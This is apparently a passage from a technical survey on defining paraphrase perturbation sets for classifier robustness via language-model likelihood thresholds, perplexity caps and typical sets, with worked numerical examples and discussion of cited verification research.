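# Likelihood thresholds and sampling support as perturbation sets for LLM paraphrasers

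## Perturbation sets, latent codes and what an LLM offers instead

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. People word the same opinion in many ways, and a classifier that labels one wording "positive" and another "negative" is unreliable, even if it scores well on a benchmark. A classifier is robust to paraphrase if its label stays the same when someone rewords the input. To test or prove this property, one must first decide which rewordings count. A large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text piece by piece, can produce as many candidates as needed when given a sentence and an instruction to reword it, but deciding which candidates are acceptable is a separate step.

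The perturbation set is the set of rewordings on which the classifier must keep its answer. With f for the classifier, x for the source text and S(x) for the perturbation set, the claim at issue is

for every y in S(x), f(y) = f(x).

The claim is difficult to establish mainly because it must hold for every member of S(x). A single member with a different label refutes it, no matter how many others agree or how rarely anyone would write that member. A classifier that gives x and all its rewordings the same wrong label still satisfies the claim, which concerns stability rather than correctness. How informative the claim is also depends on the set, since every classifier passes if S(x) contains only x, and only a classifier that gives every sentence the same label passes if S(x) contains every English sentence.

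### Learned perturbation sets for images

The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers long used sets defined by a simple formula. A common choice is the norm ball {x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}, which contains every image whose difference from x has a size of at most ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this means that no pixel changes by more than ε. No such formula describes the effect of fog or of moving a lamp across a room. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, proposed learning the set from data. They use pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a perturbed version of x, such as the same photograph with fog, to train a generator that turns x into x̃.

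Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, with three networks trained together. The encoder takes both images and returns a normal distribution over latent vectors z. A latent vector, or code, is a list of numbers (128 in the rotated-digit experiments) that records what changed between the images. The prior network takes x alone and predicts the mean μ(x) and spread σ(x) of the codes to expect for that image. The decoder g takes z and x and reconstructs x̃. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior network's. Without this penalty, the encoder could put its codes anywhere, and nobody could find them from x alone.

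The learned perturbation set is then

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The perturbation set contains the decoded output of every code in a ball of radius ε. For the autoencoder, Wong and Kolter measure the radius on a standardised code u, with z = u·σ(x) + μ(x), so the ball is centred on the prior network's mean and scaled by its standard deviation. They encode real perturbations from held-out data and set ε to the distance of the farthest code from the centre. This gave 14 for rotated, shifted and skewed handwritten digits from MNIST, and 28 for corrupted versions of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

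This construction does not ensure that the learned set resembles the real one, so Wong and Kolter state two conditions that the learned set should meet on a real pair (x, x̃). The necessary subset condition requires S(x) to contain a close approximation of x̃, meaning some x′ with d(x′, x̃) < δ, where d is a distance between images and δ is small. The sufficient likelihood condition treats the set as a probability distribution, with codes drawn from a normal distribution cut off at radius ε, and requires the average likelihood of x̃ under that distribution to reach a stated minimum. A set that contains a close approximation of every real perturbation would work well for a worst-case search, but it would be almost useless for random sampling if those approximations had a vanishing share of its probability.

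Wong and Kolter also prove that ordinary training of the autoencoder works towards both conditions. For the necessary subset condition, suppose the decoder's squared error, averaged over the encoder's codes, is small, and let r be the radius that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. Some code within r then has an error of at most 1/(1 − α) times the average, because otherwise the codes within r alone would raise the average above its actual value. A small KL divergence keeps that code close to the centre that the prior network predicts, so a ball around that centre with a radius somewhat larger than r contains it. The bound for the sufficient likelihood condition is much looser because it has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the KL terms.

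The measured errors are mean squared distances on test images:

| Perturbation | Distance from the real image to the closest member found | Average distance from the real image to a random member |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, translation and skew of MNIST digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Common corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Changes of lighting in photographed scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 |

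Both conditions guard against leaving out real perturbations, but not against including strange ones. Wong and Kolter also report the largest distance that a search could find between a member of the set and the real perturbed image: 1.03 for the digits and 0.17 for the corrupted photographs, far above the figures in the table. They do not regard this as a defect in itself, since a set of rotations rightly contains images far from any one rotation. But they point out that the training objective does not limit this distance, because a function can be tiny on average and still be large in a small region. Unwanted members are a serious problem for paraphrase because a "rewording" that changes the meaning may deserve a different label, in which case a claim that requires the old label would require a wrong answer.

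### What the ball makes possible

A ball of latent codes is bounded, and the decoded image changes smoothly with the code. Standard robustness tools require little more than these two properties.

An attacker can search the ball of latent codes by following the gradient of the classifier's loss back through the decoder, moving the code in the direction that makes a wrong label more likely, and returning it to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Wong and Kolter trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against attacks of this kind. At radius 10.2, which covers about three quarters of the codes of real corruptions, it classified 55.6% of test images correctly under a 50-step attack, compared with 17.8% for a classifier trained only on corrupted images. Those percentages count the images on which the search found no error, and a better search might succeed on some of them.

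Propagating bounds through the decoder can also give a proof. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) joins the decoder and the classifier into a single network that takes the code as input. Proving that every image in S(x) is classified correctly then means proving that every code in a ball of the given radius leads to the correct label. A verifier, a program that proves or refutes such claims, computes ranges that contain every value the joined network can take on the ball. To simplify the computation, it replaces each curved function in the network with straight lines above and below it, which makes the ranges too wide. If even the widened ranges exclude a wrong label, the network cannot produce one. If they do not, the verifier may have found a spurious counterexample, a point that the widened ranges allow but the real network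 never produces. The algorithm then tightens the lines around that point and tries again.

How much this can prove depends heavily on the radius. On 100 correctly classified digits, Wu and colleagues proved robustness to rotation for 51 at radius 0.1, 11 at radius 0.2 and one at radius 0.5. Brightness changes were far easier to verify, with 99, 96 and 89 proofs at the same radii. Wong and Kolter used a radius of 14 to cover the digit transformations in their held-out data. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the proofs seem to cover only a small part of the desired region. Verifiers are still regularly tested on this task. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark whose specification is such a ball around codes for shearing a digit.

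Finally, one can add noise to the latent code. Wong and Kolter adapted randomized smoothing, a method first used on pixels, to do this. It draws many random codes, decodes each, classifies the results and picks the most common label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no shift of the code below a certain radius can change it. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not the original one, and because the margin is estimated from 10,000 random draws, the certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong for any given image. With a moderate amount of noise, the certificates covered 66.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2.7, 15.3% at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2.

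All of this depends on the quality of the generator. If the decoder draws fog badly, even a flawless proof about its images gives little assurance about real fog. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the mismatch between a formal specification and reality common and often unavoidable, and recommends that people inspect both the shifts the generator has captured and the counterexamples the verifier returns. An LLM used in place of the decoder has the same problem.

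### From the ball to a tree of probabilities

Slightly changing every pixel of a photograph produces another photograph, but nothing similar holds for sentences. Several groups have verified text classifiers on a ball around a sentence's embedding, the vector that represents it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe a problem with this approach that they call the embedding gap. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in the ball correspond to any sentence, so the proof covers mostly points that no input can reach. Shrinking the ball makes proofs easier, but it also makes the ball less likely to contain the embedding of any new sentence.

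An LLM's paraphrase can also change the meaning. Casadio and colleagues had the language model Vicuna rephrase a user's question about whether the other party is human. One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about human identity. If that sentence's embedding falls inside a verified region, the proof guarantees the wrong label for it.

An LLM that rewords text avoids the embedding gap, because everything it produces is text. Call a language model in this role a paraphraser. It has no code z that someone draws once and that fixes the whole output. (The random numbers that a sampling program consumes can play a similar part, with properties of their own.) What it has is a probability for every output. The model is autoregressive: it writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it returns a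 probability for every token that could come next, given the source x and everything written so far. One special token marks the end of the text. The probability of a complete output y with tokens y₁, …, yₙ is the product of the steps:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) · p(end|x, y₁, …, yₙ).

These probabilities form a tree. The root is the empty output, each branch adds one token, and each path from the root to an end marker spells a complete output. Each point along a path represents a prefix, the beginning of an output. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, define the probability of a prefix as the total probability of all complete outputs that begin with it. A prefix is therefore at least as probable as any of its continuations, since every output that begins with the longer string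 also begins with the shorter one. The product gives the same result because each added token multiplies the probability by at most 1.

This property, monotonicity, makes the tree useful. If a prefix has a probability of 0.001, we know without generating the outputs below it that their probabilities cannot exceed 0.001, individually or combined. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this property in machine translation to discard whole branches without losing the best translation, and a search for classifier failures can use it too. Some such shortcut is necessary because the tree is so large. As Stahlberg and Byrne note, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more twenty-token outputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

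p(y|x) is a probability distribution over finished texts only if generation ends with probability 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows that next-token probabilities can sum to 1 at every step while the finite texts together receive less than 1, with the rest going to texts that never end. For example, if the end marker has probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, half of all runs never end. A length cap, which practical systems already have, removes the problem if texts that reach the cap count as complete.

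The tree replaces the ball. It has exact probabilities, whereas the ball has only a radius, and every complete path in it is a text that a classifier can read. But it has no useful measure of distance between outputs, because even two rewordings that differ only in their first word are on separate branches from the root onward. It also has no gradient from one output to the next, and no continuous region whose image one could bound with linear functions.

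The tree also excludes no text. Language models compute next-token probabilities with softmax, a function that never returns exactly 0 or 1, so every text has some positive probability as a rewording of every other. Without restrictions on sampling, the model could output "The film was terrible" as a rewording of praise, and no useful classifier is robust to every such output. Getting a perturbation set from the tree therefore requires restricting it. The restriction can be a minimum probability, a range around a typical probability, a sampling rule that forbids unlikely tokens, or the instruction to the paraphraser combined with a check on meaning.

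### An example with eleven outputs

Suppose a classifier labels the source "The film was pretty good" positive. The paraphraser makes three choices and then stops, and each phrase counts as one token. To keep the tree small, we give all other tokens probability 0, although a real softmax would give them nonzero probability.

The output begins with "The film" (probability 0.70), "The movie" (0.26) or "This picture" (0.04). After "The film" comes "was" (0.90) or "proved" (0.10). After "The movie" comes "was" (0.60) or "proved" (0.40). Only "was" can follow "This picture". The last phrase after "The film was" or "The movie was" is "decent" (0.60), "fairly good" (0.35) or "not half bad" (0.05). After "proved" it is "decent" (0.50) or "fairly good" (0.50). After "This picture was" it is always "decent".

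| Output | Product | Probability | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was decent | 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.60 | 0.378 | positive |
| The film was fairly good | 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.35 | 0.2205 | positive |
| The film was not half bad | 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.05 | 0.0315 | negative |
| The film proved decent | 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.50 | 0.035 | positive |
| The film proved fairly good | 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.50 | 0.035 | positive |
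| The movie was decent | 0.26 × 0.60 × 0.60 | 0.0936 | positive |
| The movie was fairly good | 0.26 × 0.60 × 0.35 | 0.0546 | positive |
| The movie was not half bad | 0.26 × 0.60 × 0.05 | 0.0078 | negative |
| The movie proved decent | 0.26 × 0.40 × 0.50 | 0.052 | positive |
| The movie proved fairly good | 0.26 × 0.40 × 0.50 | 0.052 | positive |
| This picture was decent | 0.04 × 1 × 1 | 0.04 | positive |

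The eleven probabilities add up to 1. The classifier errs only on "not half bad", perhaps because it reacts to "not" and "bad" and misses the idiom. An output is a failure if the classifier labels it differently from x, and the failure mass is the total probability of all failures. Here it is 0.0315 + 0.0078 = 0.0393, so about one rewording in 25 flips the label.

The prefix "The film was" has probability 0.63, the sum of the probabilities of the three outputs below it. "This picture", "This picture was" and "This picture was decent" all have probability 0.04, so a continuation can be as probable as its prefix, but never more probable. The two failures have the same cause but are on branches that share only the root. In a ball of latent codes, one might hope to find them close together.

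Raw probability is monotonic, since extending a prefix never raises it, but some rescorings break this property. Length normalization, a popular correction in translation, divides the log probability by the number of tokens so that long outputs are not at a disadvantage. The prefix "This picture" then scores log 0.04 = −3.22 on its single token, while "This picture was decent" scores −3.22/3 = −1.07 on three. Because the score can rise as the prefix is extended, a low score at a prefix no longer rules out its continuations.

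### Verification, sound probability bounds and statistical bounds

Statements about such a tree come with guarantees of different strength, and the literature sometimes uses the word "certified" for all of them.

Verification is a proof, free of statistical error, that no member of the perturbation set is a failure. If S(x) contains all eleven outputs, verification is impossible because one of them, "The film was not half bad", is a failure. If S(x) contains only the six most probable outputs, checking each one proves that none is a failure. The two cases use the same paraphraser and classifier and differ only in the cutoff. Casadio and colleagues distinguish complete neural network verifiers, which settle every query, from incomplete ones, which may return "unknown". Some incomplete verifiers are probabilistic and can give a wrong answer with a small probability, typically 0.01%, so their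 results are not verification in the sense used here.

A sound probability bound is an interval proved to contain the failure mass. It allows for failures but limits their total probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes such intervals for the probability that a model's response has a given property, by exploring the tree and tracking the probability not yet resolved. Suppose we have checked only the three outputs that begin with "The film was". They carry 0.63 of the probability, of which 0.0315 is failure, and 0.37 remains unchecked. The failure mass therefore lies between 0.0315, if all the unchecked outputs are safe, and 0.4015, if they all fail. Checking "The movie was decent", which is safe, lowers the upper end by 0.0936. Checking "The movie was not half bad", which fails, raises the lower end by 0.0078. The interval is correct at every stage, and its ends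 meet at 0.0393 once every output has been checked.

Verifying that no output in a set fails also bounds the total probability of failure. The six most probable outputs have a combined probability of 0.8507, so a proof that none of them fails also proves that the failure probability is at most 0.1493. A small failure probability does not necessarily mean that the set contains no failures, because one improbable output in the set may still fail.

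A statistical bound is an interval computed from random samples that contains the true value with a stated confidence. The failure mass is the average of a function that equals 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere, and the simplest way to estimate it is the Monte Carlo method, which draws outputs from the paraphraser, runs the classifier on each, and takes the share of failures. Re and colleagues give the variance of this estimate. For a failure mass of 0.0393 and 100 samples, it implies a standard error of about 0.019, roughly half the failure mass. Smaller samples can miss the failures altogether. In the example, there is a 45% chance that twenty draws contain no "not half bad", and if none of the twenty is a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure mass is below about 0.14.

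Sampling makes up for this by working on any paraphraser that returns text. The bounds of Wadhwa and colleagues require next-token probabilities, so only developers testing their own models and people using open-weight models can compute them. The computation also grows with the number of prefixes that have appreciable probability, so longer and more varied outputs require more of it.

A single result can combine a sound bound with a statistical estimate. Wadhwa and colleagues compute a sound interval for each of 300 prompts, then use those prompts as a random sample to estimate how often the model is risky across a population of prompts. Similarly, for a classifier under paraphrase, the bound on the failure mass can be certain for one source sentence, while any claim about source sentences in general would depend on which sentences were sampled.

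## Sets defined by a likelihood threshold

The simplest way to cut a finite set out of the tree is to keep every output whose probability reaches a fixed minimum τ:

S_τ(x) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ τ}.

This threshold set has at most 1/τ members, whatever the model, the vocabulary or the length of the outputs. The probabilities of different outputs sum to at most 1, so if n outputs each have probability at least τ, then nτ ≤ 1 and n ≤ 1/τ. A threshold of 0.001 therefore leaves at most a thousand texts to check, whereas a ball of latent codes contains infinitely many points.

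Lowering τ can only add outputs to the set, because any output that meets a higher threshold also meets a lower one. The sets are therefore nested, like balls of growing radius. A proof for one value of τ also holds for every larger value, and a failure found at one value refutes the claim for every smaller value. For a given source text, the claim holds only when τ is above the probability of the most probable failure. In the example with eleven outputs, that failure is "The film was not half bad", with probability 0.0315.

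| τ | Largest size that 1/τ allows | Members | Total probability of the members | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 6 | 0.8507 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 10 | 0.9922 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 11 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, no output reaches the 0.4 threshold, so the set is empty and every classifier passes. A robustness claim for a threshold set therefore means little without the number of members or their total probability.

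Checking whether a given token sequence belongs to the set is easy. When the whole sequence is known, a transformer (the usual LLM architecture) can compute all the probabilities in p(y|x) in one forward pass, a single run of the model, and their product can then be compared with τ. Finding all the members is harder and requires searching the tree.

### One text, several token sequences

The classifier reads text, but the paraphraser assigns probabilities to token sequences, and several sequences can spell the same text. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" spell it too (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*). "Hello, world" has 78 encodings under GPT-2's tokenizer (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024, *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*). A tokenizer normally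 gives a string the same default encoding every time, so the model sees only default encodings in training. Softmax still gives the others some probability, and the model occasionally generates them.

The true probability of a text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all its encodings. Common practice is to use only the default encoding, which *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) criticises. But Geh and colleagues prove that computing the full sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, a problem with no known efficient method.

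The other encodings usually contribute little. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the sum by importance sampling, which draws random encodings and reweights each one to correct for how likely it was to be drawn. With GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, including the other encodings improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5% on most datasets and by at most about 2%, on transcribed speeches. For an output with a surprisal (minus the natural log of its probability) of 40 nats, 0.5% is 0.2 nats, which raises the probability by a factor of about 1.2. An increase of that size changes whether the output is in the set only if its probability is already near the threshold.

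Individual words can depart much further from the rule. Geh and colleagues report that the default encoding of "Hypnopaturist" has 0.04% of the string's probability, while another encoding has 99.48%. Under Gemma, the default encoding of " tongueless" (with a leading space) has 47.4% and an alternative has 51.8%. If that string had a total output probability of 0.06, neither encoding would reach τ = 0.05, although the string would.

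A text therefore belongs to the set if its default encoding reaches τ, since the other encodings can only add probability, but it may also belong if its default encoding falls below τ. One way to remove this uncertainty is to define the set over token sequences, which keeps the 1/τ bound exact but misses texts like " tongueless". Another is to change the paraphraser. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, block every token that would lead to a non-default encoding and rescale the remaining probabilities at that step, so each text has exactly one encoding. The rescaling slightly alters the relative probabilities of the texts, so any statement about failure mass applies to the altered paraphraser. In what follows, y is a token sequence.

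### What raw probability favours

Longer outputs tend to have lower raw probability. If the tokens of a good paraphrase have a geometric mean probability of 0.5, the paraphrase has a probability of about one in a thousand at ten tokens, one in a million at twenty, and one in a trillion at forty. A threshold low enough to include the forty-token paraphrase allows the set up to a trillion members, too many to check one by one. If τ is high enough to keep 1/τ manageable, the set excludes that paraphrase, however natural it sounds.

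Very short outputs do not have this handicap, least of all the empty output, which consists of the end marker alone. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, it was empty. This share rose with source length, and for sentences of more than 40 tokens the most probable translation was almost always empty. Beam search, a common decoding method that keeps only a few candidates at each step, had hidden the problem. With ten candidates it never returned an empty translation, because it failed to find the most probable output.

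In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran the same kind of search on seven-billion-parameter LLMs, using 1,000 instructions from a public dataset. LLaMA-7B is a base model, trained only to continue text, while Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it that other groups fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model and task | Inputs whose most probable output is empty |
|---|---|
| Transformer Base, English–German translation (Stahlberg and Byrne) | 51.8% |
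| Transformer Big, the same task (Stahlberg and Byrne) | 25.8% |
| MarianMT, Chinese–English translation (Yoshida and colleagues) | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories, story completion (Yoshida and colleagues) | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, instructions (Yoshida and colleagues) | 70.7% |
| Alpaca, instructions (Yoshida and colleagues) | 16% |
| Guanaco, instructions (Yoshida and colleagues) | 7.7% |

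Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfectly trained model can have the same defect. It can arise when there are many more good outputs than bad ones, because each good output then gets only a small share of the probability. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a share ε of the training data consists of ten equally common bad outputs. Each good translation has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the good translations are the most probable outputs as long as ε is below one third. If the task is instead to write the abstract of a scientific paper, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good answers and still only ten bad ones, the bad outputs become the most probable once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. With ε just above that threshold, a model that learned the distribution perfectly would almost never produce a bad output when sampled, yet its most probable output would be bad.

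For a paraphraser, the obvious wrong outputs are the empty text and an unchanged copy of the source. There is only one of each, while the number of valid rewordings multiplies with every phrase that has a synonym. Suppose a paraphraser copies the source 1% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among a million good rewordings. The copy has a probability of 0.01 and each rewording about 0.000001, so at any threshold between these values the set contains only the copy. Every classifier passes on such a set, because it gives the copy the same label as x. If the set contains the empty text, the classifier has to label that too, and a label different from that of x counts as a failure even though it has nothing to do with paraphrase.

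None of these studies searched a paraphrasing model, so it is uncertain how often this happens to paraphrasers. Some results hint that they share the problem. LLaMA-7B's most probable output often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's was often a piece of it. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, found poor most-probable outputs in translation, where many answers are acceptable, but not in grammar correction, where few are. Paraphrasing is closer to translation in this respect. On the other hand, fine-tuning cut the share of empty outputs from 70.7% to 16% or less, and all these models are small and old by current standards. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, observes that Alpaca and Guanaco's empty outputs occur mostly on prompts where even typical samples have a low probability. A model trained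 to give short, predictable rewordings might therefore avoid the problem.

Excluding the bad outputs by rule helps. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the exact length of the output, up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations and story endings were nearly always fluent, provided the length allowed a complete sentence. A minimum length works less well. Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter of the source's length, and many of the most probable ones were then only 0.3 to 0.5 times that length. Neither rule raises the probability of a forty-token paraphrase above a threshold of 0.001.

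### Thresholds on average surprisal

The usual repair is to judge an output by its average surprisal per token. For an output of N tokens, the condition is

−log p(y|x) / N ≤ c,

where c is a cap in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the left-hand side, so the condition limits perplexity to e^c. It amounts to a separate threshold for each length, τ_N = e^(−cN), which falls as the output grows. The forty-token paraphrase with an average token probability of 0.5 has an average surprisal of 0.69 nats, exactly the same as a ten-token paraphrase of equal quality.

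In the example with eleven outputs, every output has three tokens, so a cap of 1 nat is the same as τ = e⁻³ ≈ 0.0498 and selects the same six outputs as τ = 0.05. The two rules can select different sets only when output lengths vary. Stahlberg and Byrne tried length normalization on a little under half of their sentences and found that the best-scoring translations grew from 0.74 to 1.03 times the length of the reference. To avoid dividing by zero, they added 1 to every length. With that change, an empty output of probability 0.01 has an average surprisal of 4.6 nats and fails any cap near 1.

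Copies pass the threshold more easily when the log-likelihood is divided by length. If the paraphraser copies a forty-token source with probability 0.01, the copy's 4.6 nats average about 0.12 nats per token. Yoshida and colleagues make this point about translation systems that repeat their input. The repeated text is about as long as a valid output, so dividing by length does not lower its ranking.

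The more serious drawback is that the 1/τ bound no longer holds. An output of length N that meets the cap has a probability of at least e^(−cN), so by the argument from the start of this section, there can be up to e^(cN) outputs of that length. With c = 1, that is about 485 million outputs of twenty tokens and 2 × 10¹⁷ of forty. Some models come close to this limit. If a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of N steps and then stops, all 2^N outputs have an average surprisal of log 2, and a cap of 0.7 admits every one. Without a maximum length, the set can be infinite. A model that repeats the same word, stopping with probability 1/2 each time, gives an output of N words a probability of 2^(−(N+1)), and a cap of 1 nat admits every such output of three or more words.

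Searching the set also becomes harder, because a prefix above the cap may still begin a sequence that falls within it. With a cap of 1 nat, "The movie" is over the limit at 1.35, but "The movie was decent" averages 0.79 and belongs to the set.

Let L be the maximum output length. Surprisal never falls as an output grows, and no member's total can exceed cL, so a prefix can safely be discarded once its surprisal exceeds cL. Below that level, a high average alone doesn't justify discarding it, because the remaining tokens might all be nearly certain. In the example, cL is 3 nats, and the rule correctly removes "This picture", which has 3.22. For outputs of up to forty tokens, the same c keeps every prefix with a probability above 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, whereas a threshold of τ = 0.001 would discard any prefix above 6.9 nats.

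### A perplexity threshold built from word pairs

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) uses a perplexity threshold to define the set of permitted inputs in its threat model, a statement of what an attacker may do. The attackers try to get an LLM to answer harmful requests, and the threshold restricts them to inputs that resemble natural text.

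The score comes from an N-gram model, which predicts each token from the N − 1 tokens before it by counting how often they occurred together. Boreiko and colleagues use N = 2, so the model is a table of pairs, or bigrams. With C for the number of occurrences,

P(w₂|w₁) = C(w₁, w₂) / C(w₁).

They counted pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and computer code, and added 1 to every count so that an unseen pair would not make the perplexity infinite. They then slide a window of eight tokens along the input. A window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

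(1/P(w₂|w₁) × 1/P(w₃|w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈|w₇))^(1/7).

Boreiko and colleagues allow an input only if the perplexity of its windows stays below 38,276, a threshold chosen so that 99.9% of ten million windows of held-out text would pass. About the same share passed in a separate collection of 27,630 instructions written for chatbots, while a comparison set of deliberately unnatural strings failed.

The paper gives several reasons for not using an LLM's own perplexity. Perplexity differs from one LLM to another, so results for two models would not be comparable. It also takes a lot of compute, high values are hard to explain, and adversarial inputs can fool a neural network. A bigram score is a table lookup, and anyone can see which pair of tokens raised it. Longer N-grams worked less well because even a trillion tokens omit most sequences of five or six tokens. Natural text therefore contains many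 unseen sequences, and a threshold loose enough to allow them also allows gibberish.

The window also makes such a set easier to search. Once one window exceeds the limit, no continuation can bring it back within the limit, so the search can discard the prefix immediately. An average over the whole text does not allow this. The model's short memory also makes dynamic programming possible, which handles many outputs together.

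The perplexity limit gives no useful bound on the size of the set. The tokenizer here has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a model that rated all of them equally likely at every step would have a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the limit. The bound on the number of members is therefore larger than the number of possible token sequences. The filter excludes text only because real pair frequencies are uneven.

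The score also doesn't measure whether a sentence paraphrases the source x, because x does not appear in the formula. "The film was terrible" is ordinary English and passes the threshold as easily as "The film was decent". A bigram threshold can keep nonsense out of a perturbation set, but a separate constraint must keep the members close in meaning to the source.

### Choosing the threshold from human paraphrases

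Calibration on real text also suggests how to choose τ for a paraphraser. One method computes p(y|x) for n pairs of a source and a human-written paraphrase, none of them used in training. To keep a share 1 − α of human paraphrases, it sorts the n values and sets τ to the k-th smallest, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 pairs and α = 0.05, τ is the 50th smallest value. If the next pair is exchangeable with the collected ones, meaning that all orders of the n + 1 pairs are equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores (ties aside). The score falls below τ only if it is among the k lowest, which has probability k/(n + 1) ≤ α. In the example, the new paraphrase therefore has at least a 95% probability of being in its threshold set, even if the paraphraser's probabilities are badly wrong. This is the basic argument of conformal prediction, and it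 applies equally to a cap on average surprisal.

The guarantee is an average over sources and over the random choice of calibration pairs. It can hold overall even if nearly every paraphrase of long sources falls outside the set, which is likely when the threshold applies to raw probability. Lowering α to include these paraphrases pushes τ towards the probability of the longest ones and 1/τ towards the trillions. Capping average surprisal instead treats lengths more evenly, but the set is no longer small.

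Exchangeability can also fail outright. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 English queries into other languages, their filter rejected 68.7% of the Finnish versions and 29.0% of the German ones, compared with 0.3% of the originals. A threshold calibrated on edited news sentences could fail in the same way on hurried film reviews. Because the calibration uses only human-written paraphrases, it also does not limit how many copies, fragments or changes of meaning score above τ.

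## Sets of typical outputs

If a paraphraser copies its source 1% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among a million good rewordings, a likelihood threshold can keep only the copy, because each rewording has a probability of about one in a million. A typical set instead contains the outputs whose probability is close to that of a usual draw. Like a threshold, it excludes very improbable outputs, but it also excludes outputs that are much more probable than usual, such as the copy.

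### Surprisal and entropy

The entropy of the paraphraser's output distribution is the average surprisal, −log p(y|x), of its own random draws,

H(x) = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. The exponential e^H is an effective number of outputs, because a choice among that many equally likely outputs would have the same entropy. For the copying paraphraser, H is 13.73 nats and the effective number about 920,000. Each good rewording has a surprisal of 13.83 nats, and the copy has 4.61. A band of 1 nat on either side of the entropy therefore contains all the rewordings and excludes the copy.

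The rewordings in this example are equally probable by construction. Long random sequences come close to equal probability without being constructed that way, because a sequence's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and high and low terms tend to cancel in a long sum. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. One flip has an entropy of 0.673 nats, so the expected surprisal of the sequence is 67.3 nats, with a standard deviation of about 2. The most probable sequence, 100 heads, is atypical because its surprisal is only 51.1 nats, eight standard deviations below the mean.

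For such coins, *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) states the general result that, for any ε > 0 and any long enough sequence length, the sequences whose surprisal per flip is within ε of the entropy have a total probability of at least 1 − ε. Meister and colleagues give the version for processes with memory, which requires the process to be stationary (the rule for the next token does not depend on the position) and ergodic (one long run reveals the statistics of all runs). Text generators that stop are not ergodic, since nothing else can follow the end marker.

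### Comparing an output with the whole distribution

The classical typical set compares an output's surprisal with the entropy of the whole output distribution. For one source text it is

{y : |−log p(y|x) − H(x)| ≤ b},

where b is the half-width of the band in nats. With a length cap, H(x) exists for every paraphraser. But unless the process is stationary and ergodic, the theorem no longer ensures that the band holds much of the probability.

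In the example with eleven outputs, H is 1.899 nats and the effective number of outputs is 6.7. A band of 0.5 nats around H covers surprisals from 1.399 to 2.399. Only "The film was fairly good" (probability 0.2205) and "The movie was decent" (0.0936) fall inside it. The most probable output, "The film was decent", falls outside because its surprisal is 0.97, although the paraphraser produces it in more than a third of draws.

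A band extending b = 1.1 nats on either side of the entropy H contains the same six outputs as the threshold set for τ = 0.05. Its upper edge, 2.999 nats, corresponds to a probability of 0.0498. Its lower edge corresponds to 0.45, and no output is that probable. Every classical typical set is the threshold set for τ = e^(−(H+b)), minus any outputs that are too probable for the band. It therefore has at most e^(H+b) members, or 20 here.

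### Comparing an output with its own path

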